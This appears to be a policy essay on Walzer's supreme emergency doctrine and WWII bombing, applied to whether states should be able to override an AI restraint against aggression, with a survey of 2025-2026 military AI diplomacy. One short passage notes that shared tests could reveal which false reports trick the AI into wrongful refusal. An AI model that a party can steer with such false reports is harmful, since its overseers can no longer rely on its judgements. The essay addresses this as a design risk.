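When war broke out in 1939, President Roosevelt's *An Appeal to Great Britain, France, Italy, Germany, and Poland* asked each government to promise not to bomb civilians, on the understanding that its opponents would keep the same rule. According to *A Necessary Evil* (Land, 2018), the RAF's instructions treated such bombing as illegal. The Bomber Command Museum Archives describe British policy at the time as deliberately non-provocative. British bombers flew reconnaissance, dropped leaflets and attacked ships and ports. They could do little else well, so Britain gave up little by limiting them to these missions.

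The political philosopher Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, traces most of the later steps.

| Date | What British bombers could do |
|---|---|
| May 1940 | Attack targets in Germany at some risk to civilians, after German bombers killed more than 800 people in Rotterdam |
| June 1940 | Attack only targets that crews had identified and aimed at |
| November 1940 | Aim at the centre of a city, after the German raid on Coventry |
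| Early 1942 | Aim at built-up areas, and not at dockyards or aircraft factories |

Legro attributes this escalation to the RAF's preference for bombing cities. But Walzer notes that at the height of the German raids many British officers still wanted to aim only at military targets. The bombers couldn't hit those targets, however. In August 1941 a civil servant, David Bensusan-Butt, compared 633 photographs from bombing raids with what the crews had claimed. According to Military Wiki's *Butt Report*, he found that one in three of the aircraft recorded as attacking their target had come within five miles of it, and only one in ten over the industrial Ruhr. About a third of the aircraft sent out had not attacked the target, so fewer than a quarter of the whole force got within five miles.

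New equipment helped less than the RAF had hoped. In April 1942, 69 aircraft set out to bomb Cologne using only a radio navigation aid called Gee, and some of their bombs fell ten miles away, according to an official history published by the Government of Canada. A force this inaccurate could stop bombing Germany or choose bigger targets. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, argued for bigger targets that year, calculating that raids on working-class districts could make a third of Germans homeless by 1943.

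Churchill also said the public wanted Germany to suffer as Britain had. A 1941 poll found that about three-quarters of people in some barely bombed northern counties wanted reprisal raids, compared with 45 per cent in central London.

The exception applied to Germany but not to occupied France, where crews still had to aim at military targets. It had no time limit. In July 1942 Churchill wrote that Britain had relied on bombing as its way to win when it was fighting alone, and that the Russian and American war efforts had since opened other possibilities. He still wanted the bombing to increase. By Walzer's count, it killed some 300,000 Germans, most of them after that date. In February 1945, with the war almost won, Allied bombers killed about 25,000 people in Dresden. Churchill then drafted a memorandum questioning the bombing of cities "simply for the sake of increasing the terror", but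 withdrew it.

### Walzer's two conditions

Walzer thinks a state may override the rights of innocent people only if the danger it faces is both imminent and "of an unusual and horrifying kind", and it has no other way of fighting and winning. Imminence alone is not enough, because every losing army claims it. The enslavement or massacre of a people qualifies as horrifying, but losing territory or paying an indemnity does not. Walzer hesitantly extends the exemption to a threat against a single nation.

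By this test, he excuses the bombing of German cities from the summer of 1940, when France fell, to the summer of 1942. He condemns the rest of the campaign, when most of the killing took place.

Walzer says the leaders did wrong even in the period he excuses. The victims kept their rights, and a leader who overrides those rights must bear the guilt. Walzer doesn't propose legal punishment, but he thinks a country should find some way to assign blame. After the war, Britain gave no peerage to Arthur Harris, who had led Bomber Command since February 1942. Westminster Abbey had a plaque for the dead pilots of Fighter Command but none for those who flew the bombers. Walzer finds this treatment cruel to men who had obeyed orders, but better than nothing, since Churchill never admitted that the bombing was wrong.

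The exemption does not depend on reciprocity. Benbaji (2010) points out in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* that Walzer would have excused the bombing even if German forces had obeyed every rule of war. He excuses it because of what Germany would have done after winning. A state that follows the rules therefore cannot be sure that its civilians are safe from an enemy that accepts this doctrine.

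The philosopher John Rawls (1995), in *50 Years After Hiroshima*, accepts a narrower exemption for a decent democratic society facing an undemocratic aggressor in times of "extreme crisis". He argues that Britain qualified while it stood alone, because of the place of constitutional democracy in European culture and the peculiar evil of Nazism. Hitler accepted no political relationship with his enemies and meant to rule them by terror. Rawls thinks a democracy might do better to accept defeat if its enemy offered moderate terms. He condemns the firebombing of Tokyo and the atomic bombing of Hiroshima because the United States was never in such a crisis in its war with Japan.

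In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls gives what he calls the "supreme emergency exemption" to democratic societies facing outlaw states, as Soderberg explains in *John Rawls on Just War*. Rawls is stricter than Walzer about who may claim the exemption, but not about how long it lasted. He would end it between late 1941 and the battle of Stalingrad, which Germany lost early in 1943. Medina objects in *The Incompatibility of Rawls's Justice as Fairness and His Just War Approach* that the exemption treats innocent people merely as means, although Rawls's theory of justice requires respecting them as ends.

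### Objections and replies

Walzer's example may not meet his own conditions. Bellamy (2004), in *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, replies that Britain in 1940 was not really alone, since it had substantial help from Australia, Canada and India. He also doubts that killing civilians can ever be a military necessity, because a state wins by fighting the enemy's forces. The Butt report strengthens this objection, since bombers that missed by more than five miles were a poor means of saving Britain from invasion. Some officers wanted to use them to support the army and navy instead. Walzer partly concedes the point by calling his case a "morally important fantasy", in which city bombing was the only way to avoid a much greater chance of German victory.

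Bellamy would allow no exception to the ban on aiming at civilians, even in a supreme emergency. He argues that leaders may then accept a greater risk of killing civilians near a military target. This distinction would have made little difference to the RAF in 1941, because crews aiming at a factory at night would mostly have hit whatever lay around it. It would have mattered more later in the war, when bombers could find a refinery. Christopher Toner also rejects the exemption. Brian Orend, whom Bellamy discusses, thinks an absolute ban is too demanding for leaders, and calls a supreme emergency a tragedy in which every choice is seriously wrong.

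The philosopher C. A. J. Coady asks how Walzer can excuse terror bombing by a state while condemning terrorism by other groups. Coady defines terrorism as organised violence against non-combatants for political purposes, and the British raids fit that definition. He concludes that if states may claim the supreme emergency exemption, so may revolutionaries and religious groups, and that it would be better to allow it to nobody. According to Lowy's *Tony Coady on Michael Walzer*, Coady returns to the dispute in a later book and also challenges some of Walzer's historical examples. Crooked Timber's *Oliver Kamm, Yusuf al-Qaradawi, and the supreme emergency exception* raises the same problem for anyone who accepts the exemption but calls every defender of suicide bombing evil.

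Walzer has since accepted that terrorism might be excused in rare cases, which makes his position more consistent but gives more people an excuse. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund 2011) defends the doctrine as tightly limited. *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* (Primoratz 2010) argues that it is too vague and that attacks on civilians can be excused only to prevent a "moral disaster", such as the extermination of a people. Coady's worry seems right in practice, whatever its philosophical merits, because nearly every group that bombs civilians already believes its people face destruction.

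Daniel Statman argues that the supreme emergency exemption has no moral basis. In his example, a huge state is about to exterminate a small, decent one, which can survive only by using a weapon that will kill more innocent people than it saves. Most supporters of the exemption would let the small state use the weapon, so they cannot be choosing the lesser evil by counting deaths. Statman thinks they are relying on self-defence, which allows a victim to kill ten guilty attackers to save one life. But self-defence does not justify killing German children, who bore no responsibility for the Nazi threat.

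Benbaji replies that a regime which murders people because it believes they have no moral worth does something worse than a state that kills the innocent while recognising their rights. On this view the small state may cause more deaths to prevent a worse kind of wrong. This preserves the exemption against an enemy like the Nazis, but makes it depend on a judgement about the enemy's beliefs. Wartime governments make that judgement badly, and Rawls notes that Truman described the Japanese as beasts.

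### Could an emergency excuse starting a war?

The phrase "supreme emergency" comes from a plan to violate Norway's neutrality. In the first winter of the Second World War, German ships carried Swedish iron ore down the Norwegian coast, staying in neutral waters to avoid the British navy. Churchill, then the minister in charge of the navy, proposed to mine those waters. He told the Cabinet that in a supreme emergency the letter of the law must not obstruct the states defending it. The general staff also drafted a larger plan to send troops through Norway and Sweden, supposedly to help Finland against the Soviet Union. One battalion would have reached Finland, while three divisions held the route and seized the ore.

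The larger plan lapsed when Finland made peace in March 1940. Britain laid the mines on 8 April. Germany, which had known of the British discussions for months, invaded Norway the next day, and the ore shipments continued.

Walzer condemns the mining because there was no emergency yet. The Allied armies had not fought a battle, and the British wanted a quick victory. He says much the same about Germany's invasion of Belgium in 1914, which the German chancellor admitted was unlawful but defended as a necessity. But Walzer doesn't rule out violating a neutral country's rights in a real emergency. His doctrine mainly excuses forbidden ways of fighting a defensive war, but in such a case it could excuse aggression against a third state.

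Walzer does not allow preventive war, because a state that attacks to stop a future danger fails the condition of imminence. In a 2006 preface, he rejected the American case for invading Iraq, arguing that a regime's capacity for aggression is not a just cause of war. He does accept some strikes against an attack that is about to begin, such as Israel's in 1967, but he justifies them as self-defence, not as supreme emergency. A leader might still invoke supreme emergency by arguing that a rival will soon be too strong to stop. That argument applies imminence to the last chance to act instead of to the attack. Governments can nearly always claim that an opportunity is closing, and Bellamy reads Walzer as requiring a present danger, not the fear of a future one.

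International law is stricter than Walzer's doctrine. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state may plead necessity if breaking an obligation is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent peril. But Article 26 rules out this defence for breaches of peremptory norms such as the ban on aggression.

### Two kinds of legal exception

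Many arms treaties provide for emergencies by letting members leave. Article X of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its "supreme interests". The member must give three months' notice to the other members and the UN Security Council, and describe the events. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause. But under Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention, a member that is at war when its notice runs out remains bound.

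A state that leaves a treaty under a supreme-interests clause judges for itself whether it faces an emergency. Governments have used these clauses to change policy as well as to survive. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended the notice a day before it took effect, and claimed in 2003 that it needed to give only one more day's notice. It tested a nuclear weapon three years later. The United States used such a clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty because it wanted missile defences, although Russia, the other party, was not threatening to attack.

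In its July 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice found that using or threatening to use them would generally violate the laws of war. But it could not decide whether this would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with a state's survival at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this point, and the Court's president broke the tie. Benbaji observes that the wording fits Statman's view of the exemption as a kind of self-defence.

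A state that uses a withdrawal clause ends its whole obligation, but it must at least notify other states and explain its decision. The Court's 1996 opinion leaves the general rule in place, but does not specify who decides whether a state's survival is at stake and does not require notice. Neither would make it legal to start a war, because State A would still be bound by the UN Charter after leaving an AI treaty, and the opinion leaves uncertainty only about self-defence, which an AI restraint on aggression already permits.

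### Who could release an override

An override is an authorised procedure by which a state suspends a restraint built into its own AI. A state might want one because its AI could mistake a lawful counter-attack for aggression. It might also want an override to settle a disputed case, such as a strike against an enemy that is about to attack, or to do something plainly unlawful, such as seizing a neutral port.

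A procedure for correcting mistakes can be limited to that purpose. If B's army has crossed the border and A's system still refuses to help, an authorised official could certify that the invasion has happened, and the system could then treat the war as defence. The restraint would still apply to everything else, whereas a general override would remove it regardless of the facts.

The choice of official matters more than any other detail. A head of government can decide within minutes, but is also the person most likely to want the war. Churchill both advocated the Norwegian operation and declared the emergency, though he had to persuade the Cabinet, which delayed him for months. For a general override, A could require the consent of someone outside the chain of command, such as a senior judge or the leaders of the main parties in the legislature. A private supplier would be a poor choice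 because it is not accountable to anyone for the country's defence, and NSPM-11 already bars companies from holding a similar power over American military AI.

An override should also expire. By July 1942, Churchill himself had noticed that the original reason for bombing cities was gone, but nothing obliged him to justify the bombing again. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 was meant to create such an obligation. It requires a president who sends forces into hostilities to report to Congress within 48 hours and generally to stop after 60 days unless Congress approves. In 2011, President Obama continued bombing Libya past that limit by arguing that the campaign did not count as hostilities. For an AI, the restraint could return automatically after, say, three days unless the legislature voted to extend the override. An executive that wanted to continue would then have to win a vote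 and could not rely on a narrow definition of a term like "hostilities".

The exception could also be limited to one enemy. Britain applied different bombing rules over France and Germany for years, which suggests that armed forces can work with such a limit.

A later review would require a record of who requested the override, what evidence they gave, what the AI had refused to do and who consented. A body outside the executive should hold a copy. An inquiry should follow every use of the override, including successful ones, because otherwise the government will decide whom to blame, as Britain did with Harris. Such an inquiry would also put Walzer's idea of guilt into practice. Officials who knew an inquiry would follow would have a reason to look harder for alternatives. State A could also tell the Security Council about the override in the letter reporting its act of self-defence under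 Article 51.

### What the rival will think

An override makes A's restraint safer for A but less reassuring to B. The stag hunt shows the trade-off, with the same payoffs as before: 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for exploiting a restrained rival and 2 when neither side restrains itself. If a state that restrains itself alone gets 0, its assurance threshold is two-thirds. Now give both states an override that lets them recover part of their defence in time, raising this exposed payoff from 0 to 1. The threshold falls to

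(2 − 1) / ((4 − 3) + (2 − 1)) = 1/2.

Each state now needs less confidence in the other, but it also has less, because the other can switch off its restraint. Suppose B was 70 per cent confident in A's restraint before the overrides existed. If B's confidence drops to 55 per cent, which is still above the new threshold, B keeps its own restraint. If it drops to 40 per cent, B abandons a restraint it would have kept if neither side had an override.

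The outcome depends on how likely B thinks A is to misuse the override. If B puts that chance at m, its confidence falls to 0.7 × (1 − m). A 21 per cent chance of misuse lowers confidence to 55 per cent, and a 43 per cent chance lowers it to 40 per cent. Restraint survives if B puts the chance of misuse below about 29 per cent. A second signature or an expiry date therefore has strategic value if B can see that it is real.

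If only A has an override, the result is worse. B's exposed payoff is still 0 and its threshold is still two-thirds, so a fall to 55 per cent ends its restraint. A therefore has a reason to want B to have the same safeguard. Rawls's version of the exemption would be a bad model here, because an undemocratic B could not claim it and would have to trust A's judgement of when A was in danger. Jeremy Waldron, in *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether the idea applies neutrally, so that a state's enemies could use it too. A should expect B to copy any general override that A defends in public.

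If A declares an emergency to override its restraint before any fighting, B may see this as preparation for an attack and strike first. B also has to worry constantly if A can suspend its restraint in secret. A procedure that lifts the restraint only after certifying an invasion avoids most of this danger, because by then B has already attacked.

### The case for having no override

A restraint on aggression has less need of an emergency exception than a ban on a weapon. A state that has given up bombing cities may believe it has no other way to fight, whereas State A, which has given up only aggression, can still defend itself by any lawful means. If its AI wrongly refuses orders so rarely that A would keep the restraint whatever B does, an override could make B stop trusting A and gain A very little.

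Leaders also claim emergencies too early. The German chancellor claimed one in the first days of a war, and Churchill did so before the British army had fought a battle. Without an override, a government that wanted to invade would have to retrain or replace its AI systems, which would take time and involve many people, some of whom might object or tell the press.

The objection is that officers who fear being trapped by the restraint may remove it in advance. Article 20 of the Ottawa Convention gives governments a similar reason to leave the landmine ban in peacetime. A general staff that had seen its AI refuse lawful orders in exercises would probably demand the restraint's removal at the first sign of tension with B.

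A procedure for correcting mistakes addresses most of that fear without giving anyone the power to suspend the restraint. A still could not use its AI to seize a neutral port, even in a war for its survival. Walzer might find this too strict, but Britain made such an exception in Norway and gained nothing, while the Norwegians spent five years under occupation.

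## Partial coalitions on military AI

State A can also adopt a restraint with other willing states, without B. Since 2023, governments have tried this with military AI in general, through a series of summits, an American declaration and United Nations talks on autonomous weapons. None of the resulting texts would make an AI refuse to help start a war. They deal with how armed forces develop AI and use it in combat, so a government could comply fully and still use well-tested, well-supervised systems to plan an invasion. But these efforts show which states join such coalitions, and how much a coalition can do when the strongest powers stay out.

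### The summits

The Netherlands and South Korea started the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The first two counts below come from RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), a commentary by two researchers in Singapore. The last count comes from the list of endorsers in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026).

| Summit | Text | Endorsers | United States | China |
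|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 45 by July 2026 | No | No |

All three texts are voluntary. The Call to Action did little more than affirm that people remain responsible for decisions made with AI and invite governments to write national strategies. The Blueprint was more specific, saying that military AI must comply with international law and that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

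Pathways to Action contains 20 principles. It affirms human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourages clear chains of command, risk assessments, rigorous testing and training for operators. It also calls for states to share information about how they oversee military AI, "where consistent with national security". It omits human control over nuclear weapons. RSIS considers this unsurprising, since nuclear-armed states want no conditions on their arsenals.

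Only 35 of the 85 governments at A Coruña signed the declaration on the day, according to Waldersee (2026), in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. Delegates told her that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. RSIS mentions fears that the United States might annex Greenland, and says the summit took place months late and lost momentum. Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies than before. These explanations come from delegates and analysts, not from the US or Chinese governments. The quarrel over Greenland also cannot explain why China did not sign.

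The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but fear ending up more limited than their adversaries. That description fits the A Coruña text poorly, because an army that tests its weapons and trains its operators is usually better off whatever the enemy does. The principles disadvantage a state only where they slow it down or expose its secrets, and the national security clause protects the secrets. Governments that refused to sign may have worried less about these 20 principles than about stricter ones that might follow.

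The list of endorsers also shows that some states will sign without their rivals. Ukraine signed while fighting Russia, and Pakistan signed although India did not. But Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which had just left the landmine treaty, did not sign, though Finland, which also left it, did. Iceland and Panama signed too, but they have no army, so they gave up nothing.

### The American Political Declaration

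The United States announced its own text at the Hague summit in February, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, and published a revised version with ten measures that November. The revised declaration says states should review the legality of military AI and have senior officials oversee its most consequential uses. They should define what each system is for, test it for those uses, train the people who operate it and try to reduce unintended bias. They should also be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. The February draft included human control over nuclear weapons, but the final text dropped it.

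By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed the declaration, most of them American allies or partners. Russia and China had not. The declaration is not legally binding and has no inspectors. The endorsers met in Maryland in March 2024 to discuss how to carry it out.

The declaration's current standing is doubtful. A government can stop following a voluntary declaration without telling anyone, so the lack of a formal American exit would prove little. The United States has since declined to sign the A Coruña text, which asks for many of the same things, and has voted against a UN resolution on military AI that the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored. The Department of War's January 2026 memorandum also put speed ahead of perfecting alignment. American forces may still test their systems and review their legality for their own reasons, but other governments can no longer assume that Washington will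 press them to do the same.

A coalition built around one great power depends heavily on that power's politics. REAIM has continued after losing both the United States and China because middle powers run it, although RSIS notes that the A Coruña summit ended without any sign of a fourth summit.

### The votes in the General Assembly

Every year since 2023, the UN General Assembly has voted on a resolution from Austria about lethal autonomous weapons. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind states.

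| Assembly vote | For | Against | Abstained | States against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The opponents' names come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Action Treaty* (2024) and two UN press releases, *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. China abstained in 2023 and 2025. India was an opponent in 2023 but neither opposed the 2025 resolution nor abstained on it.

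The United States moved the other way, opposing the 2025 resolution after opposing neither of the earlier ones. The change was more in American policy than in the resolution, because the 2025 text was hardly more demanding. The 2024 resolution had created a new UN forum on autonomous weapons, which 96 states attended in May 2025. The 2025 resolution encouraged further exchanges and asked the experts already working on the subject to finish, "with a view to future negotiations". *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), published by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, called the resolution's approach modest.

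Opposition to the broader resolution on military AI also grew. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it in committee in 2024, but the United States, Israel and Burundi joined them in voting against its successor in the General Assembly in December 2025. The successor still passed by 167 votes to five.

In October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee for a new resolution on autonomous weapons. The Red Cross says this resolution called on states to negotiate an instrument.

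### The experts' text of September 2026

The detailed work takes place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the 1980 treaty whose consensus rule blocked a full ban on landmines. In 2023 its members told a group of government experts to draft the elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be a treaty. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed to it.

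Most importantly, the text defines an autonomous weapon. The previous December's draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. Before the final text was adopted, the group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, explained in a session that the United Nations transcribed that the definition covers what a system can do rather than what its makers designed it for, so a manufacturer cannot avoid it by calling a weapon a surveillance drone. The definition applies if soldiers tell a weapon to look for tanks and it decides which ones to hit, but not if they pick out a particular enemy formation and send the weapon against it, because then they have chosen the targets themselves.

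The rest of the text affirms that the laws of war apply to these weapons and requires control and human judgement in their use. It also covers accountability and ways to reduce risk, such as making sure users understand a weapon's likely effects.

The group cut much of the text to reach consensus, which left some of its supporters unhappy. According to an automatic transcript of a meeting the following week, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. France listed missing subjects, including legal reviews of modified weapons and limits on a system's ability to change its own mission parameters. Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous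 weapons* (2026).

A state may concede little by joining a consensus, as Türkiye showed. Before the text was final, Türkiye stated for the record that the elements created no new obligations, that the word "must" referred only to duties a state already had, and that the work should not become the basis for a binding instrument. It then said it was ready to accept the report.

### The Review Conference of November 2026

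The treaty's members met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November to decide what to do with the text. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of the year. In a video message, he urged delegates to move towards negotiating one (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

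Around 100 states wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press.

Russia had told the September meeting that existing law fully covers weapons that use AI, and that it saw no convincing argument for new restrictions. It agreed that humans should control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians in war. During the conference, its procedural objections forced several formal meetings to be cancelled, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

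The United States sounded more constructive in September. It praised the new definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, then asked for several more years of expert work and a voluntary exchange of information on how states apply the law. This would give armed forces useful guidance without committing Washington to a treaty. Israel has long argued that the existing laws of war are enough, and it voted with Russia and the United States in 2025. China committed itself to very little in September, saying that it supported developing rules and wanted a mandate that everyone could accept.

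The states that wanted binding rules also disagreed about how hard to push. Austria insisted that another round of discussion would solve nothing. France was willing to negotiate a treaty but offered to accept whatever mandate could win consensus, and Switzerland was open to combining binding rules with voluntary ones.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028, then recommend whether it should bind states. Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, calling this a "significant achievement", and a campaigner calling it "pushing the can down the road". Nakamitsu has a point, because the previous group could only draft elements of an instrument and the new one can draft the whole text. But any of the 128 members can still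 prevent the instrument from becoming a treaty.

Support for new rules shrinks as the commitment becomes firmer. In October, 163 states voted for a resolution. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) counts 130 states that have said they favour a binding instrument. In August it counted just over 70 that were ready to negotiate one from the experts' draft. The difference is partly because many UN members have not joined the 1980 convention, but a government's vote for a resolution is still a poor guide to what it will sign.

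### Schelling's minimum coalition

Thomas Schelling offered a way to judge whether a coalition is big enough to be worth joining. In his 1973 essay *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving*, he extended the prisoner's dilemma to many players and looked for the minimum coalition, the smallest group whose members would be better off restraining themselves than if nobody did, even though outsiders carry on as before.

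Suppose ten states each have an autonomous weapon that sometimes attacks by mistake. A state that gives up its weapon loses 9 in military usefulness, but it also prevents accidents, which benefits each of the ten states, itself included, by 2. If no state gives up its weapon, each gets 0.

| States that give up the weapon | Each of them gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7 | 2 |
| 4 | −1 | 8 |
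| 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 | 11 | – |

The minimum coalition has five members. They benefit from forming it, even though outsiders gain ten times as much.

A coalition of five can also hold together. If one member left, the other four would lose by continuing their restraint and would presumably abandon it too, so the deserter would end with 0 instead of 1. With six members, a deserter could expect the remaining five to continue, and would get 10 instead of 3. A coalition larger than the minimum therefore needs some way to punish or shame members who leave.

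The states in this example are all equally dangerous. Suppose instead that two great powers cause most of the accidents, so that restraint by either one is worth 6 to every state, while restraint by any of the eight smaller states is worth only 1. If all eight smaller states give up the weapon, each gets 8 − 9 = −1, so no coalition of smaller states alone would benefit its members. One great power and four smaller states would gain 6 + 4 − 9 = 1 each. The two great powers could gain 12 − 9 = 3 each without anyone else, which is one reason the understandings between Washington and Beijing are of interest.

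Whether the 45 endorsements at A Coruña make a big enough coalition therefore depends on what states give up by adopting a restraint and on who causes the danger. Testing and training require a state to give up so little that it gains even if no other state does the same. But if the restraint means giving up a weapon that armies find useful, 45 states without the United States, China or Russia may be too few.

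### What a coalition can do without the rivals

One argument for such a coalition is that its members fight alongside each other. Of the 45 A Coruña endorsers, 24 belong to NATO. If they test their systems to the same standard, a Dutch commander can rely on a Spanish drone, and manufacturers can design for one set of rules. At the summit, UNIDIR (2026) and the UN human rights office launched voluntary guidelines for companies that make military AI, with Microsoft among those working on them. A large group of buyers could require their suppliers to follow such guidelines.

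The coalition might also use its control over chip supplies. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea all endorsed the A Coruña text, and their companies make much of the world's chip-making equipment and memory chips. These countries could in theory refuse to sell to armed forces that ignore the principles, but the text includes no such measure. Cutting off supplies would also be hard, because a small autonomous drone can run on cheap commercial parts, many of them Chinese.

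Campaigners put more hope in stigma. A treaty among willing states could make autonomous weapons disreputable, so that outsiders would have to justify using them. India evidently takes this possibility seriously, since it told the September meeting that states should avoid stigmatising new technologies. But autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatise than gas or landmines, because a government accused of using them could plausibly say that a person was at the controls. A drone that chooses its own target can look exactly like one with a pilot, and public information often does not show how much a human was involved in an attack, as the Turkish news site Anews points out.

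One objection to the coalition is that it leaves out the countries with the most advanced military AI, which RSIS says will remain free to pursue strategic advantage. Its members might then accept rules that slow them down without reducing the danger from countries outside the coalition. A government may also use its signature to claim progress without changing anything. And members may leave or stop complying when they feel threatened, as some members of the landmine treaty did.

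These objections are strong against a coalition that asks its members to give up useful weapons, but weak against one that helps them build more reliable ones. Because the REAIM texts mostly serve the second purpose, they are worth having but provide little evidence of whether states would give up useful weapons if their rivals did not.

### A consensus forum or a treaty outside it

States that want binding rules could wait for the experts to finish in 2028, or negotiate a treaty of their own.

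The consensus forum has got Russia, the United States, China and India to accept a common definition of an autonomous weapon, which a separate treaty could not have done. These states will now find it harder to claim that nobody knows what the rules would cover. South Africa wants to negotiate a treaty but warned in September against moving the talks elsewhere, and South Korea stressed the need to keep all the major states involved. Russia also opposes moving the talks, but its reasons are easier to doubt because it can block any agreement in the current forum.

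Human Rights Watch (2026) complains that some states have used the consensus rule to block progress. Together with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, it had asked for a treaty to be negotiated within a year. A state that does not want a treaty loses nothing by agreeing to talks every two years, since it can keep developing autonomous weapons in the meantime. Stop Killer Robots argues that states that still value international law must go ahead without any that will not join.

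Article 8 of the 1980 convention offers one possible way to do this. Any member can propose a new protocol, and if a majority of members agree, the Secretary-General calls a conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots puts the majority at 65 members and counts 66 that had already said they were ready to negotiate from the experts' draft. But a state that is willing to negotiate alongside the great powers may refuse to start without them. Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol in the same way as the original convention, which they adopted by consensus, so an opponent could attend the conference and claim a veto there too.

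A vote in the General Assembly would avoid the veto, as would a separate conference like the one that produced the landmine ban. States used the Assembly to negotiate the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in 2017. By late 2025, 95 states had signed it, none of them nuclear-armed. A treaty on autonomous weapons might do no better. Armies could mostly manage without antipersonnel mines, but many now expect to depend on autonomous weapons, and Russia and Ukraine are both rushing to develop them.

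The willing states should probably use both. They lose little by taking part until 2028, because the new mandate does not stop them from drafting binding rules among themselves, and they can use the agreed definition in their own treaty. If the experts then fail to recommend a binding instrument, the states will have little reason to wait longer. An outside treaty would be most useful if it began with rules that benefit members whatever non-members do, such as a duty to review modified weapons. A ban on weapons that target people, which campaigners also want, would require much more of states that border Russia.

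### A coalition for refusing aggression

The UN talks are a poor place to seek a restraint on aggression, because the 1980 convention regulates weapons and does not cover when a state may go to war. The talks' emphasis on human control could even work against such a restraint. An official who disliked State A's restraint could argue that an AI that refuses an order weakens the chain of command. But refusing to help with an attack is very different from launching one without permission.

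A coalition of willing states could still make the restraint safer for A without B's help. In the earlier stag hunt, if A's AI wrongly refused to help in lawful defence 30 per cent of the time, A's exposed payoff would be 1.75, and to keep the restraint A would need to believe that B was at least 20 per cent likely to show restraint too. If pooling exercises and test cases with its partners cut A's error rate to 10 per cent, A could keep the restraint whatever B did.

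Pooling tests is also risky because more people would know which false reports make the AI refuse. If one of them told B, the error rate in a real attack could be far higher than in any exercise.

Members would also gain some protection from each other. Greece and Türkiye, which both endorsed the A Coruña text, came close to war over two uninhabited islets in 1996, and each might value a check on the other's war planning even if Russia never accepted one. This protection would mean little to Spain and Portugal, which do not expect to fight each other.

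## American and Chinese pledges on human control

The United States and China both declined to sign the A Coruña declaration, but they have agreed with each other that people should stay in control of certain decisions about AI and weapons. The oldest pledge of this kind concerns nuclear weapons and began with three Western governments, which made it without waiting for their rivals. These pledges show how a restraint that one side adopts alone can become a shared one, though they do not restrain aggression itself, because a person in control can still start a war.

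### The nuclear pledge, 2022 to 2024

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that they would keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. They attached no conditions. In May 2024 an American official, Paul Dean, invited China and Russia to make similar statements. The sequence resembled Osgood's scheme, in which a state takes a step and then invites its rival to respond.

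American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva that same month, apparently without discussing nuclear launch decisions, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*, a report in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. In November, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima and affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House published this wording, and the Chinese government's summary of the meeting included the same point.

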